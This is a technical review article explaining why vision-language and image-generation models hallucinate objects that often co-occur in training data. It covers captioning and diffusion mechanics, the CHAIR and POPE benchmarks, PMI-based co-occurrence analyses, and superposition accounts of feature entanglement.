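# Feature Entanglement: Why Vision-Language and Image-Generating Models Make Up Objects That Often Appear Together in Training Data

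## Made-up objects, the models that produce them, and how they are counted

A made-up object is one that a caption names but the image does not contain, or one that a generated image shows but the prompt did not call for. Researchers usually call this error object hallucination. It occurs in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text, and in text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written prompt. Models often add objects that tend to accompany the real ones, such as chairs around a table.

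Shi, Yang and Liu (2025) give a typical example in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, for a detailed description of a picture of an airplane over water. The caption correctly describes the airplane, the sky and the calm water, but its second paragraph adds "several birds scattered throughout the scene", some close to the surface and others higher up. The picture shows no birds. Shi and colleagues use the caption to illustrate a correction method that edits the model's internal state, and one caption cannot establish where the birds came from. Co-occurrence, the appearance of two concepts in the same training example, is an obvious possible cause, since birds and airplanes both appear in pictures of open sky. But the model could also have mistaken a speck in the picture for birds, or been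 led to them by the text it had already written.

### How a vision-language model writes a caption

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model called Vicuna. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and the projector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then reads the converted vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence and continues it with a reply. The projector has only two layers, while *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 in the vision encoder and 32 in the 7B version's language model.

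The original LLaVA was simpler still. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix as the projector:

H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g the vision encoder, Z the vectors it produces, W the projection matrix, and H the vectors that reach the language model.

The reply comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the output layer, the last layer of the language model, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The decoding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For an image V, an instruction Q and a reply of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

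p(x₁ … xₙ | V, Q) = p(x₁ | V, Q) × p(x₂ | V, Q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | V, Q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the image and the words already written, but the formula does not fix how much each of the two counts. A model can therefore rely on its language prior, its prediction of the next word from the preceding text alone, and write "birds" with little support from the image.

Training raises this same probability for replies that the developers supply. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the projector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then adjusted the projector and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. A text-only GPT-4 had written the answers from captions and object coordinates, without the photographs they described. The photographs came from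 COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspect that such synthetic answers contain details that do not match the image and so mislead the models trained on them.

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it could. It differs from ending a caption sooner, which shortens the output without changing the model.

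### How a text-to-image model generates a picture

Most of the research on made-up objects in generated images concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. An autoencoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a network called the denoiser estimates the noise from the result. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise samples and noise levels:

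‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, zₜ is the noisy latent at level t, y is the prompt, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate.

Generation reverses the process. According to *What the DAAM* (2022), the program fills the latent with random noise, feeds in the prompt, removes noise over many steps and decodes the final latent into an image.

The prompt steers every one of those steps. A text encoder turns it into a list of vectors, and layers inside the denoiser combine them with the emerging picture by cross-attention:

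attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the picture, and the keys K and values V come from the prompt. Q and V have different meanings in the caption formula. The length of the vectors is d, and the softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Each location in the picture receives a weighted mixture of the prompt's vectors.

The prompt names a few objects but doesn't limit the image to them, and the denoiser has to fill the rest of the frame with something that resembles its training images. This makes it harder to judge whether an object is unrequested than whether it is absent. Few people would object to clouds in an image of an airplane over water, even if the prompt doesn't mention them, but a flock of birds is more clearly an addition. Whether an object counts as unrequested also depends on the prompt. When Shi and colleagues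 gave the faulty airplane caption to a text-to-image model, the resulting image contained birds, which was not an error by the model because the caption mentioned them.

### CLIP, which both kinds of model borrow

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, for N² combinations. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Training raises it for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so each step compared about a billion combinations.

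Vision-language models often reuse CLIP's image encoder. The original LLaVA used the one from CLIP ViT-L/14, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a higher-resolution version. Text-to-image models often reuse CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the one from CLIP ViT-L/14, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Text-to-image models don't have to use CLIP, since Rombach and colleagues also trained their own text encoder together with the denoiser.

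CLIP learns by matching whole captions to whole images. If a photograph's caption mentions an airplane and birds, and the other captions in the batch are about kitchens and football, CLIP can identify the right caption from the airplane alone. The training objective does not separately check that each named object is in the picture.

### What feature entanglement is, and what it is not

Feature entanglement is a learned overlap between two concepts, so that evidence for one also raises the model's internal signal for the other. In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is shown a dining table by itself but may also describe chairs around it and a coffee cup. They attribute this to training, which draws together the internal representations of objects that often appear together. The presence of one object then makes the model more likely to describe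 the other, whether or not it is in the image.

Feature entanglement is narrower than spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is any regularity that holds in the training data but does not determine what is true in a particular case, such as skis appearing with snow. A model can act on one without any overlap between its representations of the two objects, for instance because the word "snow" makes the word "skis" a likely continuation. The phrase "feature entanglement" also has a second use in the literature. *Revis* (2026) applies it to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its output, when a vector meant to carry visual information also carries the language prior.

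Several other faults resemble made-up objects. In misrecognition, the model misidentifies a real object, such as mistaking a distant kite for a bird. Another fault is attaching a property to the wrong object, as when a prompt for a red car and a blue bus produces a red bus. A third is omission, as when the prompt asks for an airplane and a bird but the picture shows only the airplane. Omission matters more in generation than in captioning. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, point out that captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything in the scene.

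Misrecognition is the hardest of these to separate from entanglement because the output can be the same word. The word "bird" in a caption doesn't show whether the model mistook a kite for a bird or inferred a bird from an airplane alone. Rohrbach and colleagues treat visual misclassification and over-reliance on language priors as the two leading causes of made-up objects, but their measure of the error counts both in the same way.

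### Counting made-up objects in captions: CHAIR and recall

That measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms:

CHAIR-i = mentioned objects that are absent / all mentioned objects

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR because the usual scores, which compare a caption with captions written by people, can be higher for a caption that includes a made-up object. In one of their examples, a woman is talking on a cell phone, and a captioning model adds that she is sitting on a bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity score, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. The faulty caption does worse on CHAIR. It names a person, a phone and a bench, and one of the three is made up, so its CHAIR-i is 1/3, while the correct caption's is 0.

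Scoring works by matching words. The program looks only for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, using a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. It must not count "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the image's labels or its human-written captions. Both sources are necessary because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the captions leave out many labeled objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source inflates the error rate.

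The airplane caption names two objects on the list of 80, airplane and bird; water and sky are not on it. The image contains no birds, so CHAIR-i is 1/2 if each object is counted once, and the caption counts as one failure for CHAIR-s. Counting every mention would instead give a CHAIR-i of 3/8, because the caption mentions the airplane five times and the birds three times. Neither score counts objects outside the list, so an invented lighthouse would not have changed either one.

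A model can reach a perfect CHAIR score by writing almost nothing, which is why Shi and colleagues insist on reading it beside recall:

recall = objects in the image that the caption mentions / all objects in the image

If the airplane is the only listed object in the picture, the faulty caption has a recall of 1, as would the single word "airplane". Shi and colleagues also compute a combined score to reward models that have both high recall and a low hallucination rate. Its balanced form is 2rq / (r + q), where r is recall and q is 1 minus the hallucination rate, and it is high only when r and q are both high.

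### Asking directly: POPE

CHAIR scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for a caption using four similar prompts, and its CHAIR-i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. They proposed the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) as a steadier alternative. It replaces the open caption with yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a bird in the image?"

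Li and colleagues took 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each and asked l = 6 questions about every image. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, and the other k = l/2 = 3 concern objects that are absent. The three settings of the test differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. A denotes the set of objects absent from an image.

| Setting | Absent objects in the questions |
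|---|---|
| Random | k objects drawn at random from A |
| Popular | the k objects in A that appear in the most images of the dataset |
| Adversarial | the k objects in A that appear most often together with the objects really in the image |

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms when asked, not the share it mentions unprompted in a caption.

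F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 66.7%. This baseline weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that POPE is stable, which is that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65% over four wordings of the question. LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in their main tests, and a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about the same however the question is phrased. Their comparison with captions is stronger evidence for POPE. MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model, answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only 5 of those appeared in its captions.

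The adversarial setting is the most relevant to co-occurrence. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes it as a test of reliance on language priors, but that is slightly too strong, because the setting selects objects by how often they appear together, and a wrong "yes" could just as well come from the visual side of the model. Objects that are common in photographs also appear often beside nearly everything else, so the adversarial questions partly repeat the popular ones. The gap between the adversarial and popular settings is therefore a better guide to the effect of co-occurrence than the gap between adversarial and random.

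Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, still call CHAIR and POPE the two standard probes, and their main test model is still LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023. They also note that a remedy can improve results on one measure but not the other. POPE needs only a one-token answer, whereas errors can appear anywhere in a caption's hundreds of tokens, so a correction applied during generation can lower the CHAIR score without changing the POPE score.

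## How often objects appear together in training data, and what that predicts

The raw counts behind POPE's adversarial questions favour objects that are common everywhere. Separating a real association from mere popularity takes a little probability.

### Joint frequency, conditional probability and PMI

Suppose a training set has N examples, of which n(A) contain concept A, n(B) contain concept B and n(A, B) contain both. The shares P(A) and P(B) are n(A)/N and n(B)/N. The joint frequency is the share of examples with both concepts:

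P(A, B) = n(A, B) / N

The conditional probability is the share of the examples with A that also contain B:

P(B | A) = P(A, B) / P(A)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint frequency with the one that chance would produce if the two concepts had no connection:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

A PMI of 0 means the pair is exactly as common as chance predicts. Each additional unit doubles the ratio, and a negative value means the pair is less common than chance predicts.

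In a hypothetical training set of one million images, airplanes appear in 1%, birds in 2%, and both in 0.1%. P(bird | airplane) is 0.1/1, or 10%, five times the base rate for birds. If the two appeared independently, they would share 200 images, but they share 1,000, so the PMI is log₂(5), or about 2.3. PMI is the same in both directions, but conditional probability is not, since only 5% of the images with birds also contain an airplane.

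PMI can be very high for rare pairs on almost no evidence. If two words each appear in ten captions out of a million, and share five of them, their PMI is about 15.6. Researchers also usually count words in captions, which leave out much of what the pictures show, so the counts are only a rough measure of how often objects appear together in the pictures themselves.

### Co-occurrence as evidence

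A 10% chance of a bird is useful information, and Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine it with what the image shows. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of a bird given the airplane and the image = odds of a bird given the airplane × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the visual evidence if the airplane picture contains a bird, divided by its probability if the picture doesn't. A 10% prior equals odds of 1 to 9, so the ratio must reach 9 before a bird is as likely as not. Without the airplane, the prior would be 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the ratio would have to reach 49.

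The table continues the invented example, with made-up likelihood ratios:

| What the image shows | Likelihood ratio for a bird | Probability with a 2% prior | Probability with a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, empty sky | 1 to 100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Nothing informative | 1 to 1 | 2% | 10% |
| A speck that may be a bird | 9 to 1 | 16% | 50% |
| A clear view of a bird | 1,000 to 1 | 95% | 99% |

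Using co-occurrence is therefore sound inference. A model that ignored the airplane would be wrong about specks more often, at least on pictures like those in its training set. The prior matters most when the image is ambiguous and hardly at all when it is clear. Models go wrong when they give co-occurrence too much weight relative to the image.

If a model ignored a clear, empty sky, its probability of a bird would stay at 10% when it should be 0.1%. A program that samples words in proportion to their probability would then add birds to about one in ten airplane captions, while a program that always picks the likelier option would add none. Ignoring the image therefore can't fully explain why a model regularly reports birds in empty skies. The model may have misread part of the picture or learned a stronger association than the training data counts justify.

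A model can overestimate an association by counting the same evidence twice. In the example, an airplane multiplies the odds of a bird by 49/9, or about 5.4. If open sky carries much the same information as the airplane, a model that treats the two as separate clues applies nearly the same factor twice. Applying it twice instead of once raises the probability of a bird from 10% to 38%, before the model uses any evidence of the bird itself. The counts can also be right for the training set but wrong for a particular picture, such as one of an airplane in a hangar.

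### The co-occurrence score

An early attempt to connect these counts with actual errors came from Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave each caption a co-occurrence score. For every made-up object i in the caption, and every other object j that the caption mentions, the score adds

|S(i) ∩ S(j)| / ( |S(i)| + |S(j)| )

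where S(i) is the set of descriptions that mention object i. Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 when the two objects always appear together. For the invented airplanes and birds it is 1,000/30,000, or about 0.03.

This score doesn't correct for how common each object is the way PMI does. Two unrelated objects that are each in half of all images would appear together in a quarter of them by chance. Their PMI would be 0, but their term in the score would be 0.25, more than seven times the term for the airplane and the bird.

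Zhou and colleagues applied the score to captions that MiniGPT-4 wrote for 5,000 COCO training images, using the 80 COCO object labels. They report that captions with made-up objects tend to have higher scores. This comparison is correlational because they did not manipulate the captions or the counts. As printed, the formula also sums only over made-up objects, so a caption with no made-up objects scores zero and the difference follows from the definition. Summing over all the objects in a caption would avoid that problem, but caption length would then confound the comparison, because longer captions mention more pairs of objects and have more chances to include an error.

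Zhou and colleagues add a theorem about a simplified model with two objects. It states that training on a sample in which fewer examples contain both objects lowers the error on the second one. Their proof arrives at an error rate that simplifies to

error ≈ Φ( −m / √(m + 2d/(ρN)) )

Here ρ is the fraction of training samples with both objects, m measures the strength of the signal for the two objects, d is the number of features, N is the number of samples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof requires this error to rise with ρ, but it falls. With m = 1 and d/N = 1, for example, it falls from about 38% at ρ = 0.2 to about 30% at ρ = 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the test image contains either both objects or neither, which excludes the case of the airplane without birds. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that co-occurrence causes the error.

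### PMI and the accuracy of CLIP and LLaVA

If a model relies on familiar pairs, it should also be worse at recognising a real object when it appears with unfamiliar ones. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this on CLIP. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. After removing words like "the" and reducing the rest to their dictionary forms, they kept the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times, which limits the problem of rare pairs. These words form about 236 million possible pairs, too many to balance by hand.

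Their formulas, as printed, divide the counts by the number of words or word pairs rather than the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount, so rankings and correlations don't change, but a PMI of zero no longer means that two words appear together as often as they would by chance.

Qu and Xie then chose 200,000 pairs from across the full range of PMI, each combining another word with a class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, such as one describing a blueberry muffin perched on a marksman's rifle, and the text-to-image model Flux.1-dev generated the picture. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified each picture by comparing it with a short caption for each ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest.

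Flux.1-dev may also draw unusual pairs badly, so the generator may have been at fault in that test, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. Their second test mostly avoids this problem by using real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a picture of another object, at most 10% of the size of the original, at a random position in each photograph. CLIP was again less accurate when the pasted object had a low PMI with the main one. They also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a LAION-400M CLIP encoder and tested it on visual question answering, using VQAv2 for general questions about images and TextVQA for questions that require reading text in them.

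| Model and test | Correlation between PMI and accuracy (r) | Accuracy gap, top 5% against bottom 5% of PMI |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, open-ended VQAv2 questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes-or-no VQAv2 questions | 0.80 | 4 points |

The accuracy gaps are more informative than the correlations. CLIP is either right or wrong about a single picture, so a 14-point gap in accuracy could not produce an r of 0.97 across individual pictures. The correlation must describe averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI. It shows that average accuracy changes very regularly with PMI, not that PMI explains nearly all of CLIP's mistakes.

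Qu and Xie did not vary co-occurrence in the training data in any of their tests, so the link between training counts and accuracy remains correlational. Their only intervention was in the pasting test, where they changed the images. The results for LLaVA are the hardest to interpret. Qu and Xie computed PMI from the words of the question and the correct answer together, and a question with an unusual answer may be hard for other reasons. When they used the public LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, the LAION counts predicted accuracy about as well, with gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on open-ended VQAv2. They attribute this to similar pair frequencies across different collections of web data. But the language model inside LLaVA has also learned from text with similar statistics, so the encoder may not be the only source of the effect.

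These tests mostly measure whether models miss objects, not whether they make them up. Qu and Xie's closest evidence on made-up objects is that LLaVA answers "yes" more often when the words in a question have a high PMI (r = 0.77). They conclude that the model tends to say "yes" to such questions whatever the image shows, but they measured this only on questions whose correct answer was "yes". Better recognition of familiar pairs would produce the same pattern, and only questions about absent objects could distinguish between the two explanations.

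A learned correction can be narrow. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the gap on new photographs of that kind shrank from 10 points to 1, but on the generated pictures this training made little difference compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

### Planting a correlation on purpose

To show that a correlation in the training data causes errors, researchers have to vary the correlation and keep the rest of the data the same. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with text-only language models in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. They linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. Each person has the attribute assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise gets one drawn at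 random from all possible values.

With K possible values, the probability that a person has the attribute assigned to the surname is

P(assigned value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If all the values are equally common overall, the PMI is log₂(1 + ρ(K − 1)). For example, if K = 100, a ρ of 0.04 makes the assigned value five times as likely as chance, like the birds and airplanes above, and a ρ of 0.9 makes it 90 times as likely. The strongest associations in the experiment are therefore probably much stronger than those between most pairs of objects in photographs.

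Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then asked them about people who were not in the training data. As ρ rose, the models' false answers matched the surname's assigned attribute more often. The same happened when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented profiles. Since only the strength of the planted link changed, this is good evidence that a correlation in training data can cause made-up answers.

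The made-up answers also became harder to detect as the link between surname and birthplace (ρ) grew stronger. In one test, Wang and colleagues changed the middle names of 2,000 known people to create fictional people with familiar surnames, then asked where people in both groups were born. Detection methods that look for low confidence, or for signs of error in the model's internal state, worked well in some cases at ρ = 0 and much worse at ρ = 0.9. This is because a strong link lets a model guess a birthplace confidently from the surname, whereas a model with no basis for a guess is detectably uncertain.

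Wang and colleagues also show this in a theoretical model. In one region of the input space, 99% of examples are labelled +1 and 1% are labelled −1, so the best prediction there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove, under technical assumptions, that a type of regression that fits its training data perfectly and still generalises well will approach this value for unseen examples too. That confidence is reasonable on average, but a detector that flags only outputs below some threshold under 0.98 will miss the 1% of cases in which the prediction is wrong.

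The experiment also shows a limit on the effect. Wang and colleagues trained some models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, these models refused less often when asked about strangers and gave fewer correct answers about people they had learned about. But in one mid-sized model that was examined in detail, almost all of the lost correct answers became unnecessary refusals. The model hardly ever gave a false attribute for a person it knew, even at ρ = 0.9. The planted link filled gaps in the model's knowledge but did not overwrite specific facts. A captioning model with a clear view of an empty sky resembles the model that knows the person, so the experiment can't explain why the captioning model would still add birds.

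Wang and colleagues could only measure correlations in existing models. They asked GPT-5 and three openly available models factual questions, and measured how often the entities in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the entities appeared together more often, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten runs. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model chose the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which appears in far fewer articles with the phrase "computer scientist".

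### Relations between objects, and sounds in video

The pattern also extends to relations between objects. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested models with yes-or-no questions about relations, such as whether a person is riding a bike. It found that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed a relation more often when that relation often appears with something in the question or the image. A man swinging a bat often stands in dirt in the COCO captions, and a person near a bike is usually riding it. When shown someone who was only holding a hair dryer, the model answered that the person was drying her hair.

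Another of their pictures shows a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball but correctly denied that a "cat" was. The image was the same both times, so the different answers must have come from the wording of the question. Relations may be especially prone to such errors because captions contain less information about them. Wu and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 object words per COCO caption but only 1.3 relation words. Their evidence is correlational and rests on a few examples and on error rates for selected phrases.

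Sound adds another kind of pair, such as a visible hammer and the noise of hammering. Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, applied the co-occurrence score of Zhou and colleagues to three open models that process video and audio, and found higher scores for questions that the models answered with a made-up object or sound. They also asked about absent sounds that often go with a visible object, and about absent objects that often go with an audible sound. The figures show how often each model correctly answered "no":

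| Model | Absent object, related sound present | Absent sound, related object present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 49% |
| FAVOR | 85% | 53% |
| GroundingGPT | 35% | 1% |
| Reka Core | 87% | 84% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 99% | 97% |

All six models did worse on absent sounds, though the last two only slightly. Leng and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on vision because their training data contain more of it, but they did not test this by changing the data. GroundingGPT's scores mainly reflect that it answered "yes" to nearly everything. The table also doesn't include absent sounds that rarely accompany the visible object for comparison, so we can't tell the effect of co-occurrence from a general weakness in hearing.

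Larger models don't seem to solve the problem, at least in the range of sizes tested. Qu and Xie found that the accuracy gap on generated pictures fell only from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 in the largest. In the surname experiment, as ρ rose, models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters deteriorated in much the same way. Leng and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision whose language models had 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. When asked about common or commonly associated things that were absent from a video, the models correctly answered "no" 91.5%, 88% and 93.5% of the time, respectively. Size helped more with videos that contradict common sense, such as fish flying through the air. The smallest model correctly said that the ordinary version wasn't shown 55% of the time, and the largest did so 75.5% of the time.

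## How co-occurring concepts come to overlap inside a model

How often two concepts appear together in the training data can affect a caption only if training has stored that information in the model. It might be stored in the arrangement of the vectors that represent concepts. Feature entanglement would then appear as similar vectors for "airplane" and "bird".

### Concepts as directions

Many researchers assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the internal state as a sum:

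h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here h is the internal state, wᵢ is the direction for concept i, and xᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. A later layer can recover xᵢ by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly xᵢ, because the other concepts contribute nothing to it.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent many more concepts than that. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues call the use of these extra directions superposition. It works because most concepts are absent from any one input, but it causes interference, in which each concept that is present slightly raises or lowers the readings of others.

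### A worked example, and how later layers can correct for overlap

Suppose the directions for "airplane" (a) and "bird" (b) both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.4. A picture shows an airplane with a strength of 5 and no bird, so h = 5a. The bird reading is then

b · h = 5 × 0.4 = 2

although there is no bird. A layer that takes this reading at face value has evidence for a bird that comes entirely from the airplane.

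The layer can avoid the mistake by solving for both strengths together. If s_a and s_b are the true strengths, the two readings are

a · h = s_a + 0.4 s_b = 5

b · h = 0.4 s_a + s_b = 2

Subtracting 0.4 times the first equation from the second gives 0.84 s_b = 0, so s_b = 0 and s_a = 5. A single dot product with (b − 0.4a)/0.84 is enough to get the corrected bird strength, because that direction is at right angles to a. So overlap produces a made-up bird only if the later layers fail to correct for it.

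The correction amplifies any random noise in the internal state. The corrected reading has 1/(1 − c²) times the noise variance of the simple one, where c is the cosine. That is 19% more at a cosine of 0.4 and about ten times as much at 0.95. The method also can't recover every strength when there are more concepts than dimensions, because there are more unknowns than independent equations. In that case, the model has to rely on most concepts being absent.

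A threshold is a simpler correction. The layer subtracts 2 from the bird reading and sets negative results to zero (an operation called a ReLU). This removes the false bird in the example, but it also misses a real bird with a strength of 2 in a picture with no airplane. An airplane with a strength of 8 would still produce a false bird reading of 1.2.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse such corrections in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a model's internal state into many directions, with only a few active at a time. An autoencoder of this kind can make directions that are often active together more nearly perpendicular, subtract a constant, change the strength of its readings, or read a concept along a different direction from the one it uses to write it. The corrected bird reading above is an example of a separate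 reading direction. Costa and Tolooshams also argue that cosine is a poor measure of interference by itself, and propose

interference = cosine × how often both concepts are active × average product of their strengths when they are

On this measure, two concepts that are never active together have no interference, even if their cosine is large. This makes it a good measure of how two concepts interact in general, but not of the error in the airplane picture. If the model correctly leaves the bird concept inactive, the picture adds nothing to the score. If the model wrongly activates it, the picture counts the same as one with a real bird.

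Sparse autoencoders can also create overlap that isn't in the model. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that an autoencoder blends correlated concepts when it has too few directions and recovers them separately when it has enough.

### When training places correlated concepts close together

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks that compress a list of n concept strengths x into m numbers and then try to recover it:

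x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the concept directions, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between concepts. The bias b works like the threshold above. When only concept i is active, at full strength, the error in reading another concept j is ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ). A negative overlap causes no error in this case, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap.

To study correlation, Elhage and colleagues linked concepts in pairs so that both members were always present or absent together. With two pairs and two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs there wasn't room for this, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. When the model had even less capacity relative to how often the concepts appeared, each pair merged into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, which can represent "airplane and bird" but can't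 distinguish between the two. In one experiment, no pairs merged when each was present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when each was present in 25% to 50%.

When these networks had enough dimensions, they kept co-occurring concepts separate, because two concepts that are often active together have the most opportunities to interfere. A larger network with two groups of ten linked concepts and ten dimensions kept the members of each group nearly perpendicular. Co-occurrence therefore does not always make concepts overlap. The experiment is also an extreme case, since the linked concepts never appeared alone. A network that merged them was never penalised for inferring one from the other, whereas a captioning model sees many airplanes without birds.

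The results differ for real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on Wikipedia passages, each given as a list of which of the 10,000 most common words it contained. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

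Prieto and colleagues explain this by how overlap helps the network. If "December" and "Christmas" overlap, "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas" in passages with both words, so the network can recover "Christmas" with smaller weights. The reduction can be large. Recovering d concepts separately, with a ReLU to filter out interference, takes a total squared weight of about d. If the data vary along only m main directions, a network can represent them with a total of m. Word counts in real text vary mostly along a limited number of directions, but the linked pairs in Elhage and colleagues' experiment did not, which may be why the two experiments had different results.

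The network relied heavily on this for "Beatles", which was too rare to receive much capacity of its own. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input, but did much better in real passages. The other words improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar passages did not contain the word, the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal, so the network combined overlap with a correction, as in the airplane example. The correction also made the network worse at recovering words in unusual contexts, which resembles the lower accuracy that Qu and Xie found for familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations.

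The network also placed rare words in the right cluster before it could represent them accurately. The position of such a word is mostly a guess based on the words it appears with, similar to what happens when a model makes up a likely object.

### From word counts to larger models

For simple word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the link between co-occurrence counts and geometry can be calculated. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on the result that such embeddings learn the leading components of a table of normalised co-occurrence counts, which is approximately the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that the number of dimensions determines how many components the embedding keeps, so a larger embedding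 adds finer distinctions to the broad groupings that a small one keeps.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models, whose vectors change from layer to layer and depend on context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that most of the theory comes from simple models. It finds that the average behaviour of attention over a body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence, and suggests that this is one reason co-occurrence also affects the geometry of real language models.

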